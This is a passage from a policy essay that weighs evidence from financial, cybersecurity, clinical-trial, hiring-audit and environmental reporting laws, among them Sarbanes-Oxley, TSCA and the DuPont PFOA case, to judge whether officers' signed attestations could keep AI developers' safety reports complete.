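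A signature may be more informative if a company can decline to give it. *Do Ceo/Cfo Certifications Provide a Signal of Credible Financial Reporting?* (2014) found that firms whose executives chose to certify their accounts were less likely to inflate earnings. This fits the economic argument that honest companies can sign at less risk than dishonest ones. The finding does not show that signing made anyone more honest, since careful companies may have been more willing to volunteer.

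### From accounting tricks to business decisions

A company can inflate its profit in two ways. It can change an accounting estimate, for example by assuming that fewer customers will fail to pay their bills, which accountants call accrual-based earnings management. It can also change its operations by postponing advertising and research, offering discounts to bring sales forward, or producing more goods than it needs so that each one carries a smaller share of the factory's fixed costs. Accountants call this real earnings management, and the resulting accounts can be entirely accurate.

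Cohen, Dey and Lys (2007), in *Real and Accrual-based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods*, tracked earnings manipulation through accounting and through business decisions in 8,157 American companies from 1987 to 2005. To detect accounting manipulation, they estimated the normal gap between profit and cash for each industry and year, and looked for unusual gaps. To detect manipulation through business decisions, they looked for abnormal spending, production costs and cash flow. Accounting manipulation rose until 2002, when the Sarbanes-Oxley Act passed, and then fell significantly. Manipulation through business decisions had been declining before the Act and rose significantly after it.

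They then looked at companies with an obvious motive to manipulate their profits, those that had just avoided a loss, just matched the previous year's profit, or beaten analysts' forecasts by no more than a cent a share. These companies also manipulated profits less through accounting, and more through business decisions, than similar companies had before the Act. In an earlier survey that they cite, 80 per cent of participants said they would cut spending on items such as research and maintenance to reach a profit target, and 55 per cent said they would delay a new project even if doing so slightly reduced the company's value.

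An officer can truthfully certify accounts that show a profit made by cancelling research. The corresponding danger in AI is that developers will test weakly, as economic theory predicts, and so avoid bad results instead of hiding them. Auditors and regulators would also find weak testing harder to detect than hidden results. Cohen and colleagues give a similar difficulty of detection as one reason for the shift in financial reporting.

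Later researchers have questioned whether companies shifted from accounting manipulation to manipulation through business decisions. Pincus, Wu and Hwang (2020), in *Did Accrual Earnings Management Decline and Real Earnings Management Increase Post-SOX?*, supported many of the original conclusions, but found that the trends depended on some choices of method and that there was less substitution between the two kinds of manipulation after the Act. *Earnings management in the short and long term post regulation periods* disagrees more sharply, finding that both kinds fell at first, but that accounting manipulation later returned to its old level while manipulation through business decisions stayed lower. If that is right, companies did not switch methods, and their accounting improved only temporarily.

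### Why the signature cannot take the credit

Even a lasting improvement would be difficult to attribute to certification. Congress, the SEC and the stock exchanges changed many rules at about the same time. Coates and Srinivasan describe the main ones:

- The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect and discipline auditors, who had previously faced state licensing and lightly enforced self-regulation.
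- Independent audit committees took over from managers the power to hire and pay the auditor.
- Auditors could no longer sell many kinds of consulting to the companies they audited. Fees for work other than auditing fell from almost 51 per cent of what audit clients paid in 2002 to about 21 per cent in 2005.
- The lead audit partner had to change every five years.
- The stock exchanges tightened their own governance rules for listed companies.

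Executives had also just seen police arrest some of their peers. Cohen and colleagues say that bad publicity and closer attention from investors, auditors and regulators could all have contributed, and they do not credit the Act alone, much less one of its sections. Certification soon applied to every listed company, so researchers could not compare them with similar American companies that did not have to sign. Coates and Srinivasan conclude that financial reporting seems to have improved after the Act but that research on the cause is weak.

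This matters for AI law because a legislature might copy the signature requirement, which is easy to adopt, and leave out the inspectors and the independent committees. None of the Sarbanes-Oxley studies described here shows what the signature would have achieved without them.

### Weaknesses that companies did not report

The most direct evidence on completeness comes from another part of the Act. Section 404 requires a company's managers to report each year on its internal controls, the procedures meant to prevent errors and fraud in its accounts. At larger companies, the outside auditor must also give an opinion on them. A company must disclose any material weakness in its controls, though it does not have to fix it. Ge and McVay (2005), quoting the auditing standard of the time, define a material weakness as a deficiency that leaves "more than a remote likelihood" that a material error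 will not be prevented or detected.

Researchers usually cannot tell whether a company that reports no control weaknesses has none or has failed to mention them. To avoid this problem, Rice and Weber (2011), in *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, studied companies that later had to correct their published accounts and were found to have had control weaknesses when they published them. They then read what each company had said about its controls at the time.

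Only 32.4 per cent of the companies had reported a material weakness. The others and their auditors had said the controls were effective. The share reporting a weakness also declined over time, so a fall in disclosed weaknesses was not good evidence that controls were improving. An AI regulator should be similarly cautious if developers report fewer problems after an attestation law takes effect.

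Some managers who didn't report a weakness presumably didn't know about it, but incentives also seem to have mattered. Companies were less likely to report if they were larger, needed outside capital, or paid their auditor more for non-audit services. They were more likely to report if they had recently changed their managers or auditor, perhaps because newcomers had less reason to defend earlier statements. Leading AI developers are large and raise a great deal of outside capital, so on this evidence they resemble the companies that didn't report.

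Rice and Weber caution that their findings may not extend to companies whose weaknesses never led to a correction. The sample excludes any company that reported a weakness early and fixed it before it did damage, which may make reporting look rarer than it was. Still, about two-thirds of the companies in the sample gave no warning, and these were the cases in which one would have been most useful to investors.

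### The price of having warned investors

The same two researchers, with Biyu Wu, next studied what happened to companies that had not reported weak controls. *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404*, an American Accounting Association press release about their 2015 study, reports that they followed 659 companies that corrected their accounts between late 2004 and 2010. Of these, 134 had reported a material weakness in their controls beforehand and 525 had not. When they corrected their accounts, 314 of the 525 admitted that their controls had been weak.

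If the Act worked as intended, the companies that had failed to give a warning should have fared worse. On none of the four outcomes that the researchers examined did they do so. The companies that had given a warning were usually the ones that suffered more:

| Outcome after the correction | Increase in likelihood for companies that had reported a weakness |
|---|---|
| SEC enforcement action | About 6% |
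| Class-action lawsuit | 5% to 10% |
| New chief executive or finance chief within a year | 15% to 26% |
| New auditor | 6% to 9% |

The researchers controlled for the size and duration of the error and for how badly the stock market reacted. The pattern remained when they looked only at cases with some evidence of intentional misreporting. Their explanation is that a company can later claim it was unaware of a weakness only if it never disclosed it, so disclosure gives the SEC and investors' lawyers part of their case.

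This comparison does not prove that candour was a mistake. Companies that reported a weakness and still published false accounts may have been worse run in ways the researchers could not measure. Boards may also have replaced managers for ignoring a known problem rather than for disclosing it. The sample again leaves out companies that reported a weakness, fixed their controls and avoided a correction, which is the main way a company would benefit from looking hard for problems and reporting them.

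The study points to a danger for AI attestations in how penalties interact. Suppose two developers each have a model with the same dangerous capability, and one publishes the pathogen result while the other leaves it out. If someone later uses each model to cause harm, victims will quote the first developer's report in court as proof that it knew of the danger. Omitting the result remains the better strategy unless the penalty for omission, after allowing for the chance that nobody discovers it, is greater than the added liability from publishing. The three researchers point out that the law already forbade false statements about controls, but they found no sign that anyone enforced it against the companies that had stayed silent.

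Control reports are informative when companies and auditors make them honestly. A different study, described by the American Accounting Association (2017), used about 14,000 audit opinions on internal controls and found that companies whose auditors reported material weaknesses had a higher risk of fraud that had not yet come to light.

The requirement was also expensive, particularly for small companies. Coates and Srinivasan trace most of the complaints to the auditor's review of controls, not to the officers' signatures. Regulators relaxed the review in 2007, and most respondents to an SEC survey said this saved them 25 per cent or more a year. Congress later exempted companies with a market value below $75 million from the review. Even with this costly outside check, most of the companies in Rice and Weber's sample had reported no weakness in their controls.

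### Officers who signed false certificates

Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth was the first chief executive to stand trial under the certification law. Prosecutors said he had directed a fraud of about $2.7 billion. Before the trial he argued that the certification offence was unconstitutionally vague, but the judge disagreed. The case against him looked strong because five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty, and one had secretly recorded him for the FBI.

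Scrushy's signature on the certificates did not prove what he knew when he signed them. His lawyers told the jury that his subordinates had committed the fraud and hidden it from him, and that the witnesses were lying to get shorter sentences. In June 2005, after weeks of deliberation, the jury acquitted him on all 36 counts, including false certification.

The civil cases against Scrushy did not require proof beyond reasonable doubt. In 2007 he agreed to pay $81 million to settle the SEC's lawsuit, without admitting wrongdoing. In 2009 an Alabama judge found in a shareholder lawsuit that he had known of the fraud and taken part in it, and ordered him to pay almost $2.9 billion.

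One of the finance chiefs, Weston Smith, pleaded guilty to charges that included certifying a false report, and went to prison. He testified that he had wanted to resign in August 2002 rather than sign the sworn statement, but gave in after Scrushy and a colleague talked to him. He left the post soon afterwards and went to prosecutors the following year. A single case proves little, but this one suggests that requiring a personal oath can make a participant in a fraud hesitate, and that pressure from superiors can overcome that hesitation for a time.

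The SEC can bring civil suits, which are less demanding than criminal trials. In *SEC v. Jensen* (2016), a federal appeals court held that the SEC can sue officers who certify false reports as well as those who fail to certify. The court also held that section 304 of the Act lets the SEC recover certain bonuses and share profits from a chief executive or finance chief when misconduct forces the company to correct its accounts, even if the officer did nothing wrong. Maynard Jenkins, a former chief executive of the car-parts retailer CSK Auto, agreed in 2011 to return $2.8 million under section 304, although the SEC had not accused him of taking part in the fraud.

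Recovering pay doesn't require proving what the officer knew, which Scrushy's prosecutors failed to do. It also takes away part of what she stood to gain from signing. But an officer who did everything she reasonably could may lose as much as one who asked no questions, so recovering pay does little by itself to reward careful inquiry. The equivalent in AI would be to take back the bonus for a model's launch if the safety report later proved materially incomplete.

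### New York's cybersecurity certificate

Cybersecurity is closer to AI safety than financial accounting is, since companies have to judge technical risks that change quickly. Financial accounts follow detailed standards, and a missing liability has a value in dollars. Since 2018, section 500.17 of the New York Department of Financial Services' cybersecurity regulation has required banks, insurers and other financial companies to certify each year that they comply with the regulation. The department will also supervise AI developers under the RAISE Act.

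In the original form, the board or a senior officer stated that they had reviewed the necessary documents and that, to the best of their knowledge, the company's cybersecurity programme complied. The department has treated false certificates as violations in their own right. Three settlements show how they came to light:

- Residential Mortgage Services, a lender, paid $1.5 million in 2021. An intruder had got into an employee's email account, which held customers' personal data, and the company had neither investigated properly nor told the department. Officials found out during a routine examination. The company had meanwhile certified that it complied.
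- National Securities Corporation, a broker, paid $3 million in 2021 after several breaches. It had certified compliance for 2019 although it had not fully introduced multi-factor authentication, which asks users for a second proof of identity.
- Carnival, the cruise company, held New York licences to sell insurance. It paid $5 million in 2022 after four security incidents, and the department found that its certificates for three successive years had been improper.

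In each of these cases, a breach or an examination revealed the problem, not the certificate. The department then compared its findings with what the company had signed. The companies paid the penalties, not the individuals who had signed. The settlements also covered the underlying security failures, so it is unclear from them how much the false certificates added to the penalties.

The original rule was also flawed because it gave companies that did not fully comply no form on which to say so. They could not truthfully certify, so their officers could either file a false certificate or file nothing and attract attention. A November 2023 amendment lets such companies file a written acknowledgment of non-compliance instead, starting with the April 2024 filing. The company must identify each provision it failed to meet, describe the nature and extent of the failure, and give a timetable for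 fixing it or confirm that it has already done so.

The amendment also changed the certificate, which the company must now base on data and documents sufficient to demonstrate material compliance. It must keep those records for five years. The certificate's truth is therefore measured by what the company's records can prove rather than by what the officer personally knew. The chief information security officer must sign alongside the top executive, which brings in the person most likely to know about a technical failure.

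An AI law could offer the same choice. A head of safety who found, a day before the deadline, that a contractor's results were missing could sign an acknowledgment that the report was incomplete, state what was missing and promise to supply it by a certain date. Without that option, she would have to delay the launch or risk signing a false statement. But the acknowledgment is also a signed admission, much like companies' disclosures of control weaknesses under Sarbanes-Oxley. If the department fined companies that filed one more readily than those that certified falsely, officers would soon learn to certify even when their reports were incomplete.

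### Facebook's privacy certificate

The other precedent from the technology industry applies to a single company. In July 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection law, accused Facebook of violating a 2012 privacy order. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a new 20-year order, which took effect in April 2020.

The order requires Mark Zuckerberg, as chief executive, and the company's designated compliance officers to certify every quarter that its privacy programme meets the order's requirements, and every year that the company complies with the order as a whole. Each must certify independently. The FTC said a false certification would expose them to personal civil and criminal penalties. The order also set up an independent privacy committee on the company's board and required an outside assessor to review the programme every two years.

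Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement. One of them, Rohit Chopra, objected that it shielded Zuckerberg and other executives from liability for past conduct and left the company's financial incentives unchanged. He thought the threat of a future penalty for a false certificate was a poor substitute for holding executives responsible for the violations the FTC had just investigated.

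In May 2023 the FTC alleged that the company, by then called Meta, had not fully complied with the order, and proposed to tighten it. It cited gaps and weaknesses that the outside assessor had found in the privacy programme, and accused the company of misleading parents about whom their children could talk to in its Messenger Kids app. Meta rejected the allegations. The FTC acted against the company and did not charge Zuckerberg with false certification. The agency's evidence about the programme came from the assessor, who had access to the company's systems and did not rely on the executives' certifications.

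## Compliance records under reporting duties with weak or strong enforcement

Enforcement cases involve only violators who were caught. Some reporting laws leave a public record of everyone who owed a report, so researchers can count how many filed one. These records show how organisations behave when they must report but have little reason to expect a penalty.

Researchers can use these records in two ways. A before-and-after comparison follows a group through a change in the law or its enforcement. If reporting rises, that change may be the cause, but so may anything else that happened at the same time, including a change in how researchers counted. A cross-sectional comparison compares different organisations, such as companies that inspectors visited last year and companies that they did not. It can mislead because inspectors choose which companies to visit. If they start with the worst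 offenders, the inspected companies may still have more violations than the others even if every visit reduces violations.

### Clinical trials with overdue results

Like an AI developer testing for dangerous capabilities, the sponsor of a drug trial controls the test, learns the result before outsiders do, and may lose money if the result is bad. The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 requires sponsors of many trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry, within a year after researchers last measure the trial's main outcome. For a decade, people disagreed about which trials the law covered. A rule that took effect in 2017 settled this and allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to fine a sponsor more than $10,000 a day for each overdue trial.

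*Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) covers all 4,209 trials in the registry whose results were due by September 2019. Sponsors had posted 41 per cent of the results on time and another 23 per cent late. The remaining 36 per cent, or 1,523 trials, had no results in the registry. The share posted on time had not improved since July 2018.

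The researchers found no public record of a fine or any other enforcement action under the rule. They estimated that the FDA could have collected more than $4 billion in fines. When they asked the agency about this in 2018, an official said that its goal was voluntary compliance and that it concentrated on higher-risk trials and repeat offenders. Draft guidance that year proposed several levels of notice before any fine. The figures therefore describe a period before the FDA visibly used its powers. The agency issued its first formal notice of non-compliance in April 2021, to the drug company Acceleron Pharma.

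Becker's formula combines finding an omission and punishing it in a single detection probability, but in this record the two are separate. Sponsors must register their trials as well as report them, so anyone can look up which results are overdue. Omissions were therefore easy to find, but the chance of punishment was close to zero. An officer's signature would have added little evidence, since the registry already showed who had failed to report. The law also holds sponsors to their own registry entries, so a trial that looks overdue because its entry is outdated counts as a breach.

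DeVito and colleagues think that the lack of enforcement probably explains the poor compliance. That is plausible, but their data cannot test it because no sponsor had been fined. All the sponsors faced the same threat of fines, so that threat alone cannot explain why some reported on time much more often than others. The differences suggest that organisation mattered too. After adjusting for the type of trial, the researchers found that drug and device companies had about three times the odds of reporting on time that universities and other non-government sponsors had. Sponsors with the most registered trials had almost 12 times the odds of those with the fewest. The US government's own trials had the lowest rate of on-time reporting, at 31 per cent.

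Once a trial was overdue, however, a company was more likely than other sponsors to leave it unreported. Universities may often miss the deadline through disorganisation and report later, while a company with a department for meeting deadlines may have decided not to report. The registry does not record motives, so this is only a guess. If it is right, appointing a named officer with a duty of inquiry would help universities more than it would deter companies.

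Part of the apparent tripling in compliance after the 2017 rule comes from better counting. The earlier figure is from a 2015 study, which found that sponsors reported only 13 per cent of trials within a year. The researchers lacked the registry fields needed to identify the trials that the law covered, and they counted some that had no duty to report.

British universities offer a rough idea of what happens without a legal duty to report. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that, in October 2020, about nine in ten of the universities' trials with results due had none in the American registry. According to the researchers' tracking data, US law covered only four of the trials with missing results. Among trials under the legal duty, the comparable share with missing results was 36 per cent, so even an unenforced duty may have some effect.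 The gap probably overstates that effect, because British universities have less reason to use an American registry and may publish elsewhere.

Some trial results that are missing from the registry have been published elsewhere. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* traced 1,091 trials that finished between 2014 and 2017, including some that the reporting law did not cover. Only 46 per cent had results in the registry, but 69 per cent had led to a journal article. Researchers had registered only 64 per cent of the trials before they began. Late registration would be a problem in a similar registry for AI, because a developer that can register a test after seeing its result can leave out tests that went badly.

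*How to Get All Trials Reported* (Goldacre, 2015) proposed individual accountability alongside audits and better data. A University of Oxford news page suggests a gentler measure, a senior "transparency officer" who would help researchers report on time. The officer would mentor researchers but would not vouch for anything, which suits institutions that miss deadlines because they are disorganised.

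### New York City's bias audits

Employers can hide their use of software to screen job applicants more easily than trial sponsors can hide a registered trial. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, forbids employers to use such software in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

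The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each race and gender category. This is the rate at which the software selects people in that category, divided by the rate for the category it selects most often. If it selects 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a bad result and still comply, much as an AI developer can describe a dangerous model and still comply with a transparency law. Penalties start at $500 for a first violation and increase for later ones, according to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026).

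Few employers published anything. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of 19 audits in the law's first six months. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had student investigators check 391 employers, and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13.

The more than 95 per cent of employers that posted no audit did not necessarily all break the law. Some may use no such software, or may have decided that their software falls outside the legal definition. The law leaves that decision to the employer, and it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, so a company can maintain that its recruiters make the real choice. Wright and colleagues call the resulting uncertainty about whether a missing notice is a breach "null compliance".

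The problem could easily arise with AI developers. If a large developer in California reports nothing about the risks of internal use, it may have made no assessment or it may have withheld one. Requiring an attestation with each report would not help, because this developer files no report. Every large developer would have to file, and if it had nothing to report, an officer would have to sign a statement that no assessment exists. Tax authorities similarly use nil returns to distinguish people who owe nothing from people who have not filed.

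In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of how New York City enforces Local Law 144. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide, says that the state's auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had missed. The department had found one. The 17 are suspected breaches, and one company could account for several. Even so, the difference suggests that an official count of violations can depend more on how hard the regulator looked than on how companies behaved. If an AI regulator found only one incomplete report in its first year, that would be weak evidence that the other reports were complete.

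DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the state's auditors called the city's enforcement "ineffective". The auditors criticised both the department's handling of complaints and its own reviews. Complaints are a poor way to enforce this law because applicants often don't know that AI has screened them, a problem described in a Comptroller's newsletter reposted on the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025). The newsletter adds that the department had particular trouble finding breaches when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, say that the department committed to adopting most of the audit's recommendations.

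A published audit may not be thorough. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules largely leave it to the auditor, or to a standards body, to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two employers could each publish a compliant summary even if one's auditor had examined the software much more thoroughly, and a count of published audits would not show the difference.

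### Companies that report their own violations

Because environmental inspectors visit factories regularly, researchers can study whether enforcement encourages companies to be candid. Under its Audit Policy, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reduces penalties for companies that monitor their own compliance, report the violations they find and correct them. The policy is a real example of the self-reporting credit that Kaplow and Shavell modelled.

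*Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) examined what leads companies to use the Audit Policy. It found that facilities were more likely to report their own violations if they had recently faced enforcement. On this evidence, reducing penalties for self-reporting works best alongside inspections and cannot replace them.

*Corporate self-policing and the environment*, by contrast, found no evidence that inspections and enforcement increased disclosure. It compared all 551 companies that used the policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with 551 randomly chosen companies that had not used it but had been caught breaking an environmental law. The choice of comparison group may partly explain the result. Regulators often catch violators by inspecting them, so the comparison companies had probably received more inspections than a typical company that disclosed nothing, which would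 make any effect of inspections on disclosure harder to see. A link between inspections and disclosure remains likely, but the conflicting findings leave it unsettled.

The evidence is clearer on what companies confessed to. The same study found that they tended to use the policy for reporting violations, such as late or missing paperwork, and less for emissions or permit violations, which it treats as more serious. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) offers a reason. When a company investigates itself, what it learns can reach the regulator in other ways, for example through a disgruntled employee. Looking hard for a serious violation can therefore increase the company's exposure even if it intends to confess. An AI regulator that offered credit for corrections might likewise receive many amended dates and missing appendices but few hidden pathogen results. It should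 judge such a scheme by the importance of what developers reveal, because counting confessions would overstate its success.

*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) examined whether facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act behaved better after disclosing violations. On average, those that disclosed a violation and committed to monitoring themselves later had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution. Regulators also inspected them less, which Toffel and Short call an "inspection holiday". But they found evidence of both changes only among facilities that already had clean compliance records.

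The published version, Toffel and Short (2011), reports that regulators treated disclosures as a sign of effective self-policing and moved enforcement resources elsewhere. It also concludes that disclosers improved their legal compliance and environmental performance, so the lighter treatment seemed justified. Neither version proves that disclosing caused the improvement. A company might disclose because new managers had already decided to clean up, in which case its pollution would have fallen anyway.

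The working paper explains why admitting a violation might be informative even if the admission changes nothing. Many voluntary environmental programmes ask for so little that good and bad companies can both join, and the paper cites a review which found that participants did no better than non-participants. Admitting a violation is riskier than joining such a programme because it draws the regulator's attention to a real failing. A signed statement that a safety report is complete is closer to joining one of these programmes if nobody checks it. An officer's signed admission that the report is incomplete is a more credible signal, much like the acknowledgment of non-compliance that New York now accepts from banks.

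A regulator could reduce the fine for any developer that corrects its own omission, but reduce inspections only for those with a good record. It would then keep inspecting developers like the facilities whose confessions predicted no improvement.

### What a review of corporate deterrence found

Researchers asked different questions about trials, hiring and pollution, which are only three areas of regulation. Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014) tried to combine the wider evidence in *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, a systematic review for the Campbell Collaboration, which publishes reviews of social policy research. They found 265 eligible studies of whether legal measures reduce offending by companies and their staff, ranging from laboratory experiments and surveys about imaginary situations to analyses of official records.

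The reviewers grouped studies by type of measure, by whether the data covered people, companies or places, and by whether the data came from one point in time or several. They could calculate 25 average effects. Sixteen pointed towards deterrence, but only four were statistically significant and none was strong.

The table gives the averages from studies that measured correlations at a single point in time. A positive number means that more of the measure was associated with less offending.

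| Measure | Who was studied | Results combined | Average correlation | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment | Individuals | 11 | 0.03 | No |
| Punishment | Companies | 10 | 0.08 | No |
| Regulatory policy, such as inspections | Individuals | 2 | 0.10 | Yes |
| Regulatory policy, such as inspections | Companies | 18 | −0.06 | No |
| Several measures together | Individuals | 5 | 0.10 | Yes |
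| Several measures together | Companies | 6 | 0.11 | Yes |

Punishment alone had no reliable effect in any group of studies, including the few that followed companies over time. Laws alone had an average effect on companies of only about a fiftieth of a standard deviation, which just missed statistical significance.

Results on regulatory policy are mixed. The 18 results in the table lean slightly towards more offending where there was more regulation, while eight others, from studies that compared groups of companies, showed a large and significant reduction in offending. The reviewers speculate that too much regulation may provoke defiance. A simpler possibility is that regulators send more inspectors to companies that already offend more, which would link regulation to more offending even if inspections worked.

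Combining several measures was the only approach with a consistent benefit for both individuals and companies, which fits the enforcement pyramid. The benefit was small, since a correlation of 0.11 accounts for only about 1 per cent of the variation in offending between companies. The review does not establish that combinations work better than punishment. Among companies, the plausible range was 0.01 to 0.22 for combinations and −0.02 to 0.18 for punishment, so the true effects could be the same.

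The underlying studies were weak. Most of the averages drew on fewer than ten results, and every average for combined measures came from studies that looked at one moment, so they could not show whether the measures came before the change in behaviour. Where the reviewers could compare designs, the less rigorous studies tended to find more deterrence:

- In both groups where they could compare the two, studies that were not experiments found stronger effects than experiments.
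- Studies of punishment that did not adjust for other differences found stronger effects than those that did.
- Studies that asked people about their own conduct mostly found stronger effects than those using official records.

If better research tends to find smaller effects, even the modest averages in the table may be too high. But the evidence is also too weak to show that punishment fails. Many studies measured small or unlikely penalties, and the reviewers note that corporate offenders are generally unlikely to be caught and that their fines are often smaller than the harm they cause. A credible risk of a fine worth 3 per cent of turnover could have a different effect.

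*What Works* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), a journal version of the review, used 80 results from 58 studies. Among measures used on their own, only regulatory policy significantly reduced offending by companies, and its effect was inconsistent. In 2020, three of the researchers published a plan for an updated review, *Protocol for corporate crime deterrence*.

Nearly half of the results in the 2014 review concerned environmental offences, and 30 per cent concerned financial ones. The reviewers did not separate incomplete disclosure from other offences, so their averages may not apply to it. They also found too few studies of warning letters and other non-punitive measures to report an average, although a regulator following the pyramid would try these measures first with a developer that left a test out of its disclosure.

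## Companies penalised for incomplete reports to regulators

Enforcement cases show how a particular omission happened, who noticed it and what the consequences were, which averages across many companies do not. But they cover only omissions that somebody found, and nobody can know how a penalised company would have behaved without the penalty. The cases are therefore better evidence of how omissions happen and are discovered than of whether penalties prevent them.

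### Chemical companies and the 1991 audit

Section 8(e) of the US Toxic Substances Control Act requires any company that makes, imports, processes or distributes a chemical to tell the EPA immediately if it obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that the chemical poses a substantial risk to health or the environment. The EPA's guide, *Basic Information*, sets the deadline at 30 days and says that preliminary results and draft reports can be enough to trigger the duty. A company that breaks the law unknowingly is still liable for civil penalties, according to the EPA Administrative Law Reporter (2000). A similar rule for AI would require a developer to report the pathogen result soon after the test, even if it never released the model.

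By 1991 the EPA suspected that companies were holding many studies they should have reported. Its *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991) describes how some of them reasoned. A company would find tumours or birth defects in laboratory animals, weigh the finding against its other evidence, and conclude that the risk was not substantial. The EPA replied that certain serious effects should be considered for immediate reporting without this further evaluation. The companies had in effect been deciding for themselves which findings were material, although they had a stake in the decision.

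Companies complained that the penalties for late reports discouraged them from searching their old files. At the time, the law allowed penalties of up to $25,000 per violation per day, so a study one year late could in theory cost a company $9 million. The EPA offered a one-time deal instead. A company that registered would audit its files and hand over every reportable study, paying $15,000 for each one that involved effects in humans and $6,000 for each of the others. EPA policy capped each company's total at $1 million.

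The cap changed the incentive to search, because a company with only animal studies reached it at the 167th and paid nothing more for any further study. In return, participating companies waived their right to a hearing, accepted that each late study was a violation, and agreed that the EPA could count these as prior violations in any future section 8(e) case. If a company decided that a study was not reportable and the EPA later disagreed, the ordinary penalties applied. The EPA also warned companies that stayed out that it intended to pursue violations actively.

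A company official with authority to settle claims had to certify that the audit was finished and that the information in the final report was "true, accurate, and complete". The official certified anything he or she could not personally verify as the supervisor of the people who had checked it on the official's direct instructions. This is close to a completeness attestation. It has no knowledge qualifier, and it addresses the problem of a contractor's forgotten folder by making the official answer for the people who searched.

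The original deadline was 180 days. EPA soon allowed extensions for companies with many records to review, but said it would look unfavourably on requests from companies that had not yet submitted anything.

Wendy Wagner, a legal scholar, has written that the programme produced more than 10,000 studies. EPA counted about 16,500 section 8(e) submissions of all kinds between 1977 and September 2006. If the two figures count roughly the same thing, companies submitted more than half of those 29 years' reports under a single amnesty. That implies widespread under-reporting in the first 14 years of that period, when the duty to report and the daily penalties were already in force.

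The programme combined a discount, a deadline, a signature and a threat, so its results cannot be attributed to the signature alone. It also drew on existing studies. An amnesty for AI developers might lead them to disclose old test results, but it could not supply results from tests that managers had cancelled.

The EPA used similar bargains afterwards. *TSCA Enforcement Environmental Results* describes a settlement that capped Hewlett-Packard's liability for an audit of its facilities at $600,000. The audit turned up nine substantial-risk reports, each of which the agency said would otherwise have been a million-dollar case. The settlement and a change in enforcement policy prompted the chemical industry's trade association to organise the disclosure of more than 10,000 other violations. However, these concerned export notices, which fits the earlier finding that companies most readily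 disclose paperwork violations.

EPA's *EPCRA Enforcement Results* reports a more measurable success with factories that had not declared their nitrate releases. Nearly 600 companies agreed to audit more than 1,000 facilities and paid just over $1.4 million in total, or about $2,300 per company. Reporting of nitrate compounds rose from 60 per cent to 98 per cent. The agency was assessing its own initiative, and nitrate reporting is a routine matter on which companies risked little by being honest. Still, the result suggests that a regulator can get nearly complete reports without large fines where companies have simply neglected a duty.

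### DuPont and PFOA

Companies did not report everything under the 1991 amnesty. DuPont used perfluorooctanoic acid (PFOA) at a plant in West Virginia to make materials including some Teflon products, and the same section 8(e) duty applied to what it learned about the chemical. EPA (2005) listed violations involving information about human health, environmental contamination and animal toxicity. DuPont had held some of this information since 1981, when it found PFOA in the umbilical cord blood of a worker's baby. Inside Justice's *Record EPA Penalty Calls for Action, Not Celebration*, a commentary on the case, adds that the EPA accused DuPont of failing to report contamination near the plant and the results of studies into possible birth defects.

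The information came out through a private lawsuit. Rob Bilott, a lawyer for a farmer whose cattle were dying near a DuPont landfill, obtained internal documents by court order and sent a long dossier to the EPA and other agencies in 2001. The EPA filed two complaints in 2004 and later found enough to add four more counts. By then, some of the information was more than 20 years late.

In December 2005, DuPont settled for $10.25 million, then the largest civil administrative penalty in the EPA's history, and agreed to spend another $6.25 million on environmental projects. The Los Angeles Times' *DuPont Settles Charges That It Hid Toxic Risk Data* reported that the company did not admit guilt or liability. The penalty was small compared with the statutory maximum. At $25,000 a day, a single count running from 1981 to 2004 would have come to about $210 million, setting aside any dispute over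 time limits.

The chemical company 3M, which had supplied DuPont with PFOA, paid far less per count than DuPont after coming forward under an audit agreement. EPOnline's *3M To Pay $1.5 Million Penalty For TSCA Violations* (2006) reports that 3M reviewed 28 business units and facilities and paid $1,521,481 for 244 counts, or about $6,200 each. DuPont paid nearly $1.3 million for each of its eight counts. Many of 3M's violations were probably less serious, so coming forward does not explain the whole gap, but the gap gave other companies a visible reason to report their own violations before someone else found the documents.

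The DuPont settlement also required the company to spend $5 million investigating whether nine of its products could break down into PFOA, with advice from a panel of independent scientists. The AI equivalent would be to make a developer that hid a test pay for outside evaluators to run more tests, which would partly undo the developer's benefit from not knowing. The EPA says its later drinking-water orders for the area relied partly on information gathered in the settlement.

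An EPA official said at the time that the penalty sent "a strong message" about prompt reporting. In December 2010, DuPont agreed to pay $3.3 million over 57 more alleged failures to report promptly, about chemicals it had tested for uses such as water repellents. Some of these lapses may have happened before the first settlement, so they do not prove that the settlement failed to deter DuPont. But the second penalty, at about $58,000 a count, was far lighter than the first. The Center for Public Integrity noted that DuPont had received a federal stimulus grant nearly as large as its 2005 fine.

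### Honda's missing deaths and injuries

DuPont knew what it had found. Honda's case had more to do with bad records and a convenient reading of the rules.

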